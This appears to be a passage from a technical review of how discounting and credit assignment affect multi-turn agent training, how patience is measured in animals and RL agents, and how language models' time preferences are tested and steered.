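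The progress rewards resemble potential-based shaping, with test results as the potential. Ng and colleagues' guarantee requires a potential of zero at the end, which would make A's and B's total scores equal, so Ma and colleagues keep the final progress in the score. They prove that a success still always scores higher than a failure, and that the best policies stay the same if some policy can complete the task every time. Without such a policy, training may favor one that succeeds less often but passes more tests when it fails. For example, a policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.75, while one that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise passes 80% of the tests averages 0.84.

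### What happened when ProCredit discounted

Ma and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent uses to carry out everyday requests. They trained three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, on 90 tasks with up to 50 turns per attempt. The table gives the percentage of the 168 test tasks completed. Each trained model's result is an average over three training runs.

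| Training | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 19.5 | 37.3 |
| GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| GRPO with final progress added to the score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

Adding final progress to GRPO's score had no consistent benefit, so most of ProCredit's advantage seems to come from crediting progress at the turn where it happened. That advantage is clearest for the smallest model. ProCredit beat the best method that used only the final outcome by 4.1 points at 4B, but by 1.2 at 9B and 0.2 at 35B, which is within the variation between runs. On a harder set of 417 tasks, which included unfamiliar apps, it led by 3.9, 0.7 and 1.4 points respectively. It also beat GRPO by 2.4 to 3.6 points in a second environment, ToolSandbox, but that test had only 21 tasks, so these gains amount to less than one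 task.

Discounting made a larger difference. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1, which removes the discount, increased completion by about 3, 10 and 13.5 points, from the smallest model to the largest. At 9B and 35B, discounted ProCredit did worse than plain GRPO, even though it assigns credit in more detail.

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, each extra turn reduces by 5% the credit that earlier turns get from later rewards, whatever the agent does in that turn. In training groups where every attempt had succeeded, they found that the shortest attempt had the highest average credit 92% to 94% of the time. When they recalculated credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, that share fell to between 5% and 16%.

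Agents trained with γ = 0.95 took fewer turns than those trained with GRPO. Their attempts were 9% shorter with the 4B model and 20% shorter with the 9B model. With γ = 1, attempts were about as long as GRPO's. Ma and colleagues also sorted the test tasks by how often GRPO had solved them.

| Model and tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
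| 4B, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9B, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Success fell mainly on medium and hard tasks. Ma and colleagues describe success on easy tasks as almost unchanged, but it fell by 6.6 points for the 9B model. They attribute the losses to discounting, which they say removed turns that the harder tasks required. The averages fit this explanation but don't show which turns disappeared, and the breakdown by difficulty leaves out the 35B model, whose success fell the most.

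Discounting also gave the two parts of ProCredit different objectives, because the comparison between whole attempts stayed undiscounted. Some of the loss may come from that conflict rather than from shorter attempts.

### Where a discount can help

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes GiGPO, a method that uses a discount factor of γ = 0.95. GiGPO finds states that several attempts reached, such as the same page of a shopping site, and compares the actions the agent took from there. It adds this comparison to GRPO's comparison of whole attempts.

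In their example, an agent clicks on the wrong item, goes back, clicks on the right one and succeeds. In another attempt, it moves to the next page of results and fails. Without a discount, the wrong and right clicks in the successful attempt would have the same return, because success followed both. With γ = 0.95, the wrong click's return is about 10% lower because it came two turns earlier, which is correct in this case because the click was a detour.

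GiGPO beat GRPO on both main tests. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 72.8% to 86.1% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and from 56.8% to 67.4% on WebShop, the shopping site. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 12.6 and 9.1 percentage points. Feng and colleagues didn't test other values of γ, so these results don't show whether the discount contributed. The method also depends on repeated states and reduces to GRPO if there are none.

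On AppWorld, Ma and colleagues gave GiGPO the same progress rewards as ProCredit. At the three model sizes, agents trained this way completed 64.5%, 69.8% and 57.0% of tasks with γ = 0.95, and 64.7%, 75.3% and 74.4% with no discount (γ = 1), which was roughly level with GRPO. This version of GiGPO treated two moments as the same state whenever the same tests had passed, even if the apps' contents or the agent's recent actions differed, so it is a weaker test of GiGPO than a version that required exact matches.

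Neither *GEM* nor Wang and Ammanabrolu quite argue that γ below 1 is incompatible with group-based multi-turn training, although Ma and colleagues cite them for that claim. In *GEM*, Liu and colleagues consider GRPO's fixed γ of 1 a drawback because it removes the incentive to finish quickly. They trained a small model to guess a number from 1 to 50, telling it after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. Lower values of γ led to fewer guesses and moved the agent towards binary search, which halves the range each time and needs at most six guesses. Without a discount, an agent that tries every number in order earns the same reward, as long as it finishes within the turn limit.

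Wang and Ammanabrolu found that agents trained with γ = 1 succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 66% at γ = 0.99 with all other settings equal. But they used PPO on one small text-adventure task, tested it on 100 games, and applied the discount to every token. At 100 tokens per turn, γ = 0.99 per token would reduce a reward's weight by 63% for each turn of delay, far more than the 5% reduction from γ = 0.95 per turn.

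Group-based methods can also discount rewards. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) does this turn by turn to account for the order in which rewards arrive. *IterResearch* (2025) uses γ = 0.995 to discourage repeated searches and circular reasoning in research agents. In its comparison of a success in 5 steps with one in 20, the third step has a weight of 0.99 in the short attempt and 0.918 in the long one. At γ = 0.95, the weights would be 0.90 and 0.42.

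The disagreement is therefore partly about how steep the discount is relative to the task's length. The effective horizon is 20 turns at γ = 0.95 and 200 turns at γ = 0.995. Undiscounted ProCredit agents averaged more than 30 turns on hard AppWorld tasks, longer than the first horizon but much shorter than the second. Ma and colleagues compared only 0.95 and 1, so their results are evidence against a steep discount on long tasks but don't show whether a mild one would do harm.

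### Other ways to assign credit

ProCredit needs tests that can run halfway through a task and GiGPO needs states that recur, but many tasks have neither. Zhang's survey, released in April 2026 and since extended to July, covers 69 papers, many of which adapt the older approaches to credit assignment. AgentPRM uses temporal-difference learning to train a value function over turns, which avoids rerunning the environment from every turn to see what the outcome would have been. Other methods redistribute the final reward, as RUDDER does, or estimate how the result would change without a given turn.

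Language models also allow a new approach, in which a model reads a finished attempt and judges each turn. SWEET-RL trains a critic that is given information hidden from the agent, such as the correct answer. The critic guides training, but the agent must still act without that information.

Zhang warns that a model's account of what would have happened after a different action is a prediction, not an observation. The written record of an attempt may leave out something that affected the result, such as the contents of a database. Zhang shows that it may even be impossible to tell from such a record whether an action helped or hurt. A direct test would restore the environment to its state before the action, try another one, and compare the results over many runs.

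### Persistence or padding

Every tool call takes time and costs money, so designers have good reason to discourage pointless ones. Undiscounted ProCredit doesn't discourage them. If the agent in attempt C had read the list of alarms five times before changing the time, each reading would have received as much credit as the change.

As a compromise, Ma and colleagues rewarded brevity only on tasks the agent could already solve, by discounting only in groups where every attempt succeeded. The 4B model's attempts became slightly shorter with no loss of success. For the 9B and 35B models, completion was 4.5 and 4.3 points lower than with no discount. The 9B model's success fell from 78.7% to 71.1% on medium tasks and from 19.4% to 15.4% on hard ones. Rewarding shorter attempts on mastered tasks may have taught the agent to stop early in general, making it fail more often on tasks that needed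 more work.

A turn limit also puts pressure on the agent, and its effect depends on the task. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained agents on text games that take four steps to solve. Success was 55% with a limit of 6 steps, 73% with 8 and 88% with 16. On SWE-Gym, raising the limit from 10 tool calls to 40 lifted the score from 3% to 22%, although the agent with the higher limit could also write longer responses. A tight limit in training can prevent the agent from ever completing a long, successful attempt, which is a separate problem from how an agent trained on short tasks behaves on long ones.

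The restored-state comparison could identify padding by removing a turn, letting the agent continue from the same point, and measuring how often it still succeeds. The turn was padding if the success rate stays the same over many runs. Counting turns or measuring the progress made in each is not enough, because reading the alarm list, for example, passes no tests but may help the agent find the right alarm. If removing a turn like this lowers the success rate, a penalty on length would discourage something the agent needed to do.

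## How can an agent's patience be measured?

To measure an agent's patience, an experimenter has to offer it a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, vary the delay and record what the agent does, because success on a long task doesn't measure patience. Psychologists and ecologists developed several ways of doing this with animals, and most work for artificial agents with small changes.

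### Adjusting the delay

James Mazur introduced the adjusting-delay procedure in the 1980s. The subject chooses repeatedly between a small reward after a short fixed delay, which may be zero, and a larger reward after a delay that the experimenter adjusts. Cardinal, Daw and colleagues (2002), in *Local analysis of behaviour in the adjusting-delay task*, describe the usual steps:

1. Run two forced trials, each with only one option available, so that the subject experiences both rewards and the current delay.
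2. Run two free trials with both options available.
3. Lengthen the delay if the subject chose the larger-later option both times, and shorten it if the subject chose the smaller-sooner option both times. If it chose each option once, leave the delay alone.
4. Repeat until the delay settles, then average it over the last blocks of trials. This average is the indifference point.

Suppose an agent has learned the 1-or-2 choice perfectly at γ = 0.99, and the delay starts at 20 steps and changes by one step at a time. The agent keeps choosing the 2 until the delay reaches 69 steps, where waiting is worth slightly less than 1. It then takes the 1, the delay drops back to 68, and from then on the delay alternates between 68 and 69.

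The forced trials help an animal because it learns from them. A frozen policy no longer trains, so it can respond to the new delay only if its observation includes the delay or its memory carries over from one trial to the next.

Experimenters can also vary the amount of a reward instead of its delay. In *Determination of discount functions in rats with an adjusting-amount procedure*, Richards, Mitchell and colleagues (1997) gave eight rats a choice between a fixed amount of water after a delay and an adjustable amount immediately. This method suits agents that can handle only a few delays.

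### From an indifference point to a discount

At the indifference point, both options have the same value to the agent. If the agent is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after 20 steps, exponential discounting gives γ = 0.966. Hyperbolic discounting requires $2/(1+20k) = 1$, so $k = 0.05$. Both curves fit a single indifference point, but a second test with a different reward can distinguish them.

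| Choice | Indifferent at, if γ = 0.966 | Indifferent at, if k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 now or 2 later | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| 1 now or 4 later | 40 steps | 60 steps |
| 1 now or 8 later | 60 steps | 140 steps |
| 1 after 20 steps or 2 later | 40 steps | 60 steps |

Under exponential discounting, each doubling of the later reward adds another 20 steps to the delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, the delay for a reward of 4 is 60 steps, the solution to $1 + 0.05D = 4$. The difference between the two predicted delays grows with the reward, so a test with a reward of 8 needs less precise measurements than one with 4. Mazur and Biondi (2009) varied both amounts and delays in experiments with pigeons and rats, which chose between one reward and two, one and three, and three and two.

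The calculation assumes that a reward of 4 is worth twice as much to the agent as a reward of 2. Some designers clip rewards to between −1 and 1 during training, and an agent trained that way has no reason to prefer the 4.

The result also summarizes the agent's choices without identifying the discount factor in its code. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 and a 2.4% risk of losing everything at each step would also be indifferent at about 20 steps.

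### Random choices can look stable

The adjusting-delay procedure assumes that the current delay affects the subject's choices. Cardinal and colleagues tested this with eight rats over 80 daily sessions. One lever gave a sugar pellet immediately, and the other gave two pellets after a delay that started at 2 seconds and changed by 20% or 30% at a time. The group's average delay looked fairly stable at 10 to 15 seconds, but the delays for individual rats varied widely. The rats chose the two pellets about as often at long delays as at short ones, and their choices showed no consistent relation to earlier delays.

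Cardinal and colleagues then simulated subjects that chose at random, under the rules Mazur had used with pigeons in 1988. The simulated subjects met Mazur's criteria for stable behaviour after 15 sessions on average, while the real pigeons had taken 14. Random choices lengthen the delay in a quarter of blocks, shorten it in a quarter and leave it unchanged in half. With 16 blocks per session and changes of 1 second, the delay typically drifts by less than 3 seconds in a session, which can easily be mistaken for stability.

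A fixed bias also changes the result. A subject that chooses the delayed option 60% of the time, whatever the delay, lengthens the delay in 36% of blocks and shortens it in 16%. Its indifference point is therefore longer than a random subject's, which makes it appear more patient, although neither subject responds to the delay. Cardinal and colleagues conclude that a stable result doesn't prove that animals in earlier studies responded to the delay, but they don't conclude that those animals ignored it.

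The solution is to set the delays in advance and check that the agent chooses the larger reward less often as its delay grows. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens Core Affects Trait Impulsivity* used this method, giving rats a choice between one food pellet immediately and four after a delay that increased with each block of 12 trials. It fitted a curve to each rat's choices and defined the indifference point as the delay at which the rat's preference for the four pellets fell below 50%.

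Patience is much easier to measure when the agent's policy is frozen, because an experimenter can test it hundreds of times at every delay from 0 to 200 steps without changing it. If the adjusting procedure is still useful, the experimenter can also run it from two starting delays, such as 5 and 100 steps. An agent that responds to the delay should end up near the same indifference point both times.

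### Measuring how long an agent keeps waiting

In the rat experiments by Cardinal and colleagues, the levers retracted after each choice, so a rat couldn't change its mind. But in the 1-or-2 example, the agent can take the 1 at any step before the 2 arrives. *Overcoming Temptation* (2022) also models waiting as a series of choices between continuing to wait and taking an immediate reward, and uses a simulated task of waiting in line.

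Some evidence suggests that animals also keep reconsidering while they wait. In *Neural Basis of the Delayed Gratification*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained mice to wait for water and found that the activity of certain dopamine neurons rose steadily during the wait. Stimulating these neurons made the mice wait longer, and silencing them made the mice give up sooner.

A survival curve shows the share of episodes in which the agent is still waiting after each number of steps. The difficulty is that some waits end because the reward arrives, and no one can observe how much longer the agent would have waited. The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the shares that continue at each step:

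$$S(t) = \prod_{i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{q_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of episodes in which the agent is still waiting at step $i$, and $q_i$ is the number in which it quits at that step.

Suppose an experimenter runs 100 episodes, with the reward due at step 10 in half of them and at step 30 in the other half. The agent quits before step 10 in 20 episodes, 10 in each half. The reward then ends 40 of the remaining 80 waits, and the agent abandons 10 of the other 40 before step 30. The estimated chance that the agent waits 30 steps is therefore 80% × 75%, or 60%. Counting every episode in which the agent didn't quit as a full wait would give 70%, even though 40 of those waits lasted only 10 steps.

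The shape of the curve can help explain why an agent gives up. An agent that knows the delay and discounts exponentially should either take the 1 immediately or wait to the end. If the curve falls by the same proportion at every step, the agent may be occasionally choosing at random. A policy with a 2% chance of taking the 1 at each step completes 67% of 20-step waits but only 13% of 100-step waits, so it looks less patient at longer delays even though its preferences haven't changed. Testing the policy by always taking its most likely action, instead of sampling one, removes these random choices.

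A curve that stays flat until step 20 and then drops suggests that the agent has learned when the reward usually arrives and gives up when it is late.

### Foraging, where patience means leaving

Ecologists study a related choice called patch foraging. An animal feeds in a patch, such as a berry bush, where food becomes scarcer as it eats. It has to travel for a while without food to reach a fresh patch. Staying brings a smaller reward sooner, while leaving brings a larger one later, so an impatient forager stays too long.

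According to Eric Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem, a forager should leave a patch when the reward rate there falls below the average rate for the whole environment, including travel. For example, suppose a patch gives a reward of 10 on the first step, 9 on the second, 8 on the third and so on, and travel takes 5 steps. Staying for 6 steps earns 45 every 11 steps, or 4.09 per step, which is the highest possible average. The seventh step would give only 4, so the forager should leave after the sixth. If travel takes 15 steps, the forager should stay for 8 steps, which gives the highest possible average of 2.26 per step.

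Discounting lengthens the best stay because the rewards in the next patch arrive only after the journey. At γ = 0.9, the best stay in this example rises from 6 steps to 7 for the short journey and from 8 to 10 for the long one, long enough to empty the patch.

*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a simulated 3D world. Each agent moved between two patches the same distance from the centre. The reward in a patch fell by about 1% for each step the agent spent there, and entering one patch restored the other. The distance varied between 5 and 12 metres across training episodes. The researchers trained 12 agents, three at each of four discount factors. After training, each agent ran 50 episodes at each of 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres.

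The agents learned to leave before a patch ran out, after about 122 steps on average, and then travelled for about 58 steps without reward. They stayed about 10 steps longer for each extra metre between the patches, as the theorem predicts.

The agents stayed an average of 15.8 steps longer than the marginal value theorem predicts, though those with higher discount factors came closer to the prediction. When Wispinski and colleagues instead compared each agent with the best leaving time for its own discount factor, the average difference fell to 0.9 steps, which was not statistically significant. The agents had mostly learned the objective their designers gave them. That objective discounts future rewards, which the theorem does not, so it favours staying longer.

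The average error is small because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Even after the correction for discounting, the agents adapted to distance less than they should have, staying too long at 6 and 8 metres and leaving too early at 12.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about changed environments. All the test distances were within the training range. The colour of each patch also showed its current reward, so the agents didn't need to keep track of time. A patch that looked the same throughout would test timing and memory as well.

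For the theorem's average rate, Wispinski and colleagues used what each agent earned rather than the most that any agent could earn. This helps to separate an agent's decisions about when to leave from its skill at moving. An agent that travels slowly earns less on average, so under the theorem it should stay longer.

### Two tests from bsuite

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a collection of small tests that each target one ability. Two of its credit assignment tests are relevant to patience.

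In the umbrella-length test, only the agent's first decision affects the outcome, and a chain of irrelevant variables, ranging in length from 1 to 100, separates that decision from the outcome. The discounting-chain test targets problems caused by an agent's discounting horizon.

Both tests run for 1,000 episodes and measure the agent's average regret, which is the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the agent earned. The score rescales this so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 1. An agent with a quarter of the random policy's regret therefore scores 0.75.

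The score includes the episodes in which the agent is still learning. An agent that acts at random for 500 episodes and perfectly for the next 500 scores about 0.5, and so does one that performs halfway between random and perfect throughout. Plotting regret over time distinguishes slow learning from a poor final policy.

An agent could also score low on the discounting chain while following its own objective perfectly. At γ = 0.99, for example, an agent prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 1.1 after 30 steps. If the test measures total reward, this choice counts as a regret of 0.1. The umbrella test avoids this problem, but like the key-to-door task, it measures credit assignment rather than patience.

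Scores may also differ between software versions. The code page for *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)* has a warning that one update changes agents' scores, so comparisons should use the same version.

### Other explanations for waiting and giving up

An agent that does nothing looks perfectly patient in the 1-or-2 example, because the 2 arrives automatically. Requiring the agent to act to collect the 2 helps, but it could still have learned to wait regardless of what it will receive. Control trials can detect this. The answers below are for γ = 0.99.

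| Control trial | Expected choice | Possible reason for a different result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 now or 1 after 20 steps | 1 now | Waits out of habit or fails to act |
| 1 now or 1.1 after 20 steps | 1 now | Ignores how much waiting pays |
| 1 now or 2 now | 2 now | Doesn't distinguish the amounts |
| Same reward and delay for both options | No consistent preference | Prefers one action or position |
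| 2 after 20 steps, with the two actions swapped and labelled | 2 later | Repeats an action without checking what it does |

An agent may also give up because it can't remember what it is waiting for. *Impulsive Choice Predicts Poor Working Memory in Male Rats* reports a link between impulsive choice and poor memory in rats. Osband and colleagues include a test that isolates memory in artificial agents, in which the agent sees one of two signals on the first step and has to choose the matching action on the last. An agent with a recurrent network did well up to 30 steps and no better than chance beyond that, because its training covered only 30 steps at a time. If a signal shown once at the start told this agent whether a reward of 2 would arrive in 50 steps, it might fail to wait because it had forgotten the signal, rather than because it discounted the reward.

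Comparing signalled and unsignalled delays can reveal this problem. In a signalled delay, a light or countdown stays on until the reward arrives, while an unsignalled delay has no such cue. An agent that waits only during signalled delays probably values the later reward enough but can't keep track of it without the signal. But the signal has to be consistent. In the rat study, the light above the chosen lever was meant to stay on during the delay, but a programming error lit both lights for the first 19 to 25 sessions. The researchers fixed the error and ran another 20 sessions.

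An agent's sense of elapsed time should be tested separately from its patience. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, the agent observes an interval of 10 to 100 frames between two events, then has to wait equally long before looking at a target. It gets a reward only if the two intervals match closely enough. If an agent passes this test at 20 steps but still gives up on a 20-step delay, poor timing probably isn't the reason.

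The time between trials also matters, because an agent that takes the smaller, earlier reward may reach the next trial sooner and earn more in total. Cardinal and colleagues prevented this by starting trials at fixed intervals of 45 seconds, and later 70, whichever lever the rat chose.

Finally, researchers can train a new policy for each delay or test one frozen policy at many delays. The first method measures the objective and the learning algorithm. At γ = 0.99, the new policies should switch from waiting to taking the reward of 1 at a delay of about 69 steps, provided that each agent learns successfully. The second method measures how far a learned rule extends to new delays. A frozen policy trained only with a 20-step delay might give up at step 21 or wait for 200 steps, so converting its switching point into a value of γ would be misleading.

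### A test plan for a frozen policy

The plan below applies these controls to the 1-or-2 choice at γ = 0.99. During training, the agent sees the delay and the risk per step as numbers. A green light means the 2 will arrive if the agent survives the wait, and a red light means it won't. Training uses delays of 10 to 40 and 80 to 120 steps, with a 0%, 2% or 4% risk per step that the episode ends with nothing. The agent therefore learns from cases where it should wait and cases where it shouldn't.

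The designer then freezes the policy and changes one condition at a time. Unless the table gives another value, the delay is 20 steps, there is no risk, and the light is green.

| Test condition | Average return from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.64 | wait |
| Delay of 50 steps | 1.21 | wait |
| Delay of 200 steps | 0.27 | take the 1 |
| Risk of 1% per step | 1.34 | wait |
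| Risk of 5% per step | 0.59 | take the 1 |
| New shade of green | 1.64 | wait |
| New shade of red | 0 | take the 1 |

Each kind of change includes one case where waiting is better and one where taking the 1 is better, so an agent that always waits or always takes the 1 fails half of the changed conditions. Some changed values are within the range used in training, and others are outside that range. An agent that succeeds at 50 steps but fails at 200 may have learned a rule that works only near its training conditions.

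For every condition, the designer should record the survival curve and the return, and compare the return with that of the best policy that has the same observations. The designer should then run the control trials and repeat each condition using the policy's most likely actions. All of these tests should be run on several separately trained agents, because 1,000 episodes from one agent show only how that agent behaves. Wispinski and colleagues followed this principle by treating each agent's average as a single data point.

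When a frozen policy makes the wrong choice, the designer can train a new agent under that condition alone. If the new agent chooses correctly, the original policy failed to generalize to that condition. If the new agent also takes the 1 where waiting is better, γ is not the cause, because the table already accounts for it. The designer can then start some training episodes one step before the 2 arrives, and move the start progressively earlier. If the agent learns to wait this way, it was able to value the later reward but had not found it or had not connected it to waiting.

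## Do language models show stable time preferences?

Researchers can ask a language model, without a training environment, whether it would choose less money now or more money later. The question states the delay and both amounts, so the model doesn't have to learn from experience that waiting earns more. But it receives no money either way, and no training signal depends on its answer. Its time preference is stable if it trades money against time at the same rate when the amounts, the delay or irrelevant wording change.

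### Interest rates implied by choices

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. In the one-year questions, the later sum rose from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. They asked every question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half the repetitions.

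They then found the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. At a rate of 5%, compounded continuously, $100 now is worth the same as $105.13 in a year. A perfectly consistent model with that rate would take the $100 when the later payment was below $105.13 and wait when it was above. The reliability score is 1 minus the average gap between the model's actual choices and those a perfectly consistent model would make at the best-fitting rate. A model that answered at random would score about 0.5.

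The table shows six of the models. The last two columns convert each rate into the later payment at which the model would switch.

| Model | Implied annual rate | Reliability | Switches after 1 year at | Switches after 5 years at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | $104 | $121 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | $105 | $128 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | $105 | $130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | $106 | $131 |
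| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | $112 | $176 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | $112 | $177 |

Across all 16 models, the rates ranged from 3.8% to 11.4%. Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro had a reliability of at least 0.80. Newer models tended to be more consistent, but they weren't always more patient. Claude's rate fell by about half between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, while Gemini's doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

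In another test, Fish and colleagues told 15 models which interest rate the user wanted them to apply, and the models chose correctly at least 94% of the time. The models can therefore apply a rate they are given, and the implied rate is the one they use when the user doesn't specify any. Most of these implied rates are close to ordinary returns on savings and investments, so a model could arrive at them by estimating what the user could earn on $100 elsewhere. That would be financial reasoning about the user's interests and needn't involve any impatience in the model.

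The rates also can't be compared with the discount factors used in training, because nothing in these experiments links years in a question to turns in a task. A payment discounted at 5% a year loses half its value in about 14 years, while a reward discounted at γ = 0.99 per turn loses half its weight in 69 turns.

### How answers move with the wording

Fish and colleagues retested six models with 36 different names for the user. Differences between models accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the implied rate, and the name had no significant effect. This is a fairly easy test, because a name gives the model no reason to value time differently.

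Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Kirby questionnaire, using wording that might change the answers. The questionnaire is a set of 27 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The answers give an estimate of $k$, the hyperbolic discount rate per day. Someone who is indifferent between $54 today and $55 in 117 days has a $k$ of about 0.00016, and someone indifferent between $11 today and $30 in seven days has a $k$ of about 0.25. The questionnaire can't measure values of $k$ outside that range.

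Each model answered the questionnaire 30 times under each condition. In half of these runs, Ozer and Nti multiplied all amounts by 1.3, in case the models had memorized answers to the published version. Without added pressure, each model's median $k$ was between 0.0003 and 0.006. At $k = 0.001$, a model would wait up to 1,000 days for a doubled payment.

| Added wording | When the model read it | Change in *k* |
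|---|---|---|
| It has failed repeatedly, faced criticism and is frustrated | New conversation | 1.4 times higher |
| It is under pressure and should answer honestly | New conversation | 2.8 times higher |
| It is under pressure and should answer honestly | After it had already answered the questionnaire | 12.6 times higher |

The effect of the failure scenario disappeared when Ozer and Nti excluded runs in which a model answered every question with the same letter. The effect of the pressure sentence in new conversations came from four models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 didn't change, so the paper's later claim that pressure made every model discount more steeply is too strong for this condition.

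Sending the same sentence as a follow-up had a much larger effect. Of 209 conversations, 87% moved towards the immediate payments and 1.4% moved the other way. A 12.6-fold increase in $k$ from 0.001 would cut the longest acceptable wait for a doubled payment from 1,000 days to 79.

Ozer and Nti conclude that the models interpreted the repeated question as a request for a different answer. This is plausible, especially because the follow-up asked for honest responses, which could imply that the earlier ones weren't. But Ozer and Nti didn't repeat the questionnaire without mentioning pressure, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from repetition alone. In a small pilot, a Qwen model chose the later payment on all 27 questions, and its output gave the reason that an AI has no immediate need for money. After the follow-up, it chose the immediate payment on 21 of them.

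A good assistant should also change its answer when the user has a reason to value time differently. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, using a list of eight choices between small sums at different dates. Each model had to give the number of the first question on which it would switch to the later payment. They converted the answers into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, then compared the results when they told the model to be future-oriented with the results when they told it to be present-oriented.

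Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to the maximum possible difference. Both also chose later payments more often in the role of a finance minister and earlier ones when the prompt described a national disaster. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented, the opposite of the expected effect. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while the smaller Llama model's answers to the same question varied widely.

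An unchanging answer may not reflect a stable preference, because a model that ignored the prompt would also give one. Mazyaki and colleagues count such answers as a failure to adapt. They make the same criticism of all 12 models for not responding to whether the user lived in Iran, the United States or Europe. This second criticism is less convincing, because the prompts gave the user's location but no information about their finances.

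### Consistent answers that mishandle time

A model can give the same answer under different wordings and still respond to time in the wrong way. To check this, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied both the delay and the premium, which is how much more the later option pays as a fraction of the earlier one. They fitted the chance of choosing the later option with

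$$P(\text{later}) = \sigma(b_0 + b_d d + b_p r),$$

where $d$ is the delay, $r$ is the premium and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. A longer delay should make the later option less attractive, so $b_d$ should be negative. A higher premium should make it more attractive, so $b_p$ should be positive. For the model to stay indifferent as the delay grows, the premium then has to rise.

With step-by-step reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B required a smaller premium for longer delays, the opposite of the expected pattern. The larger Qwen3-8B followed the expected pattern, although it discounted only weakly over short delays. The Qwen3-4B result is a clear failure in one small model, but it doesn't show that most models have the same problem.

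A deadline is a stricter test because it can make one answer wrong whatever the model's time preference. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the user needed the money within one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

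Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. This near-even split reflected the order of the options more than uncertainty about the choice. Changing the size of the later reward made almost no difference. But when the prompt gave no deadline, the model kept its preference after Rios-Sialer and colleagues swapped the order of the options.

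They also ran the test on 29 other models. Only leading commercial models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, consistently chose the option that could meet the deadline, at rates of 95% to 100%. The smaller Claude models did so by using a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

On ordinary money questions, Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured a discount rate $k$ below 0.005 in language models, compared with about 0.013 in people. Writing out the reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 looked more patient than people, but about half the time it chose money that would arrive years too late, so a low discount rate doesn't show that a model plans well over time.

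### Changing time preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for time preference in the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. They used several methods that can give different answers:

- A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property from the activations. Probes distinguished short-term from long-term preferences best at layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy.
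- Activation patching copies part of the activations from one prompt into the model's processing of another, to see whether its choice changes. The attention component in layer 24 had the largest effect.
- Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model is running, to push it towards one kind of choice. It worked best at layers 19 to 22 and had much less effect at layer 26, where the probes were most accurate.

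Probing shows what information the activations contain, but the model may not use that information to make its choice. Patching and steering are better evidence of cause because they change the activations. At layer 22, the strongest steering that didn't noticeably damage the text multiplied the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4. If those were the only two possible completions, the chance of the long-term one would rise from about 54% to 80%. Steering in the opposite direction favoured short-term completions. Steering also shifted longer answers between dealing with immediate problems and discussing strategy.

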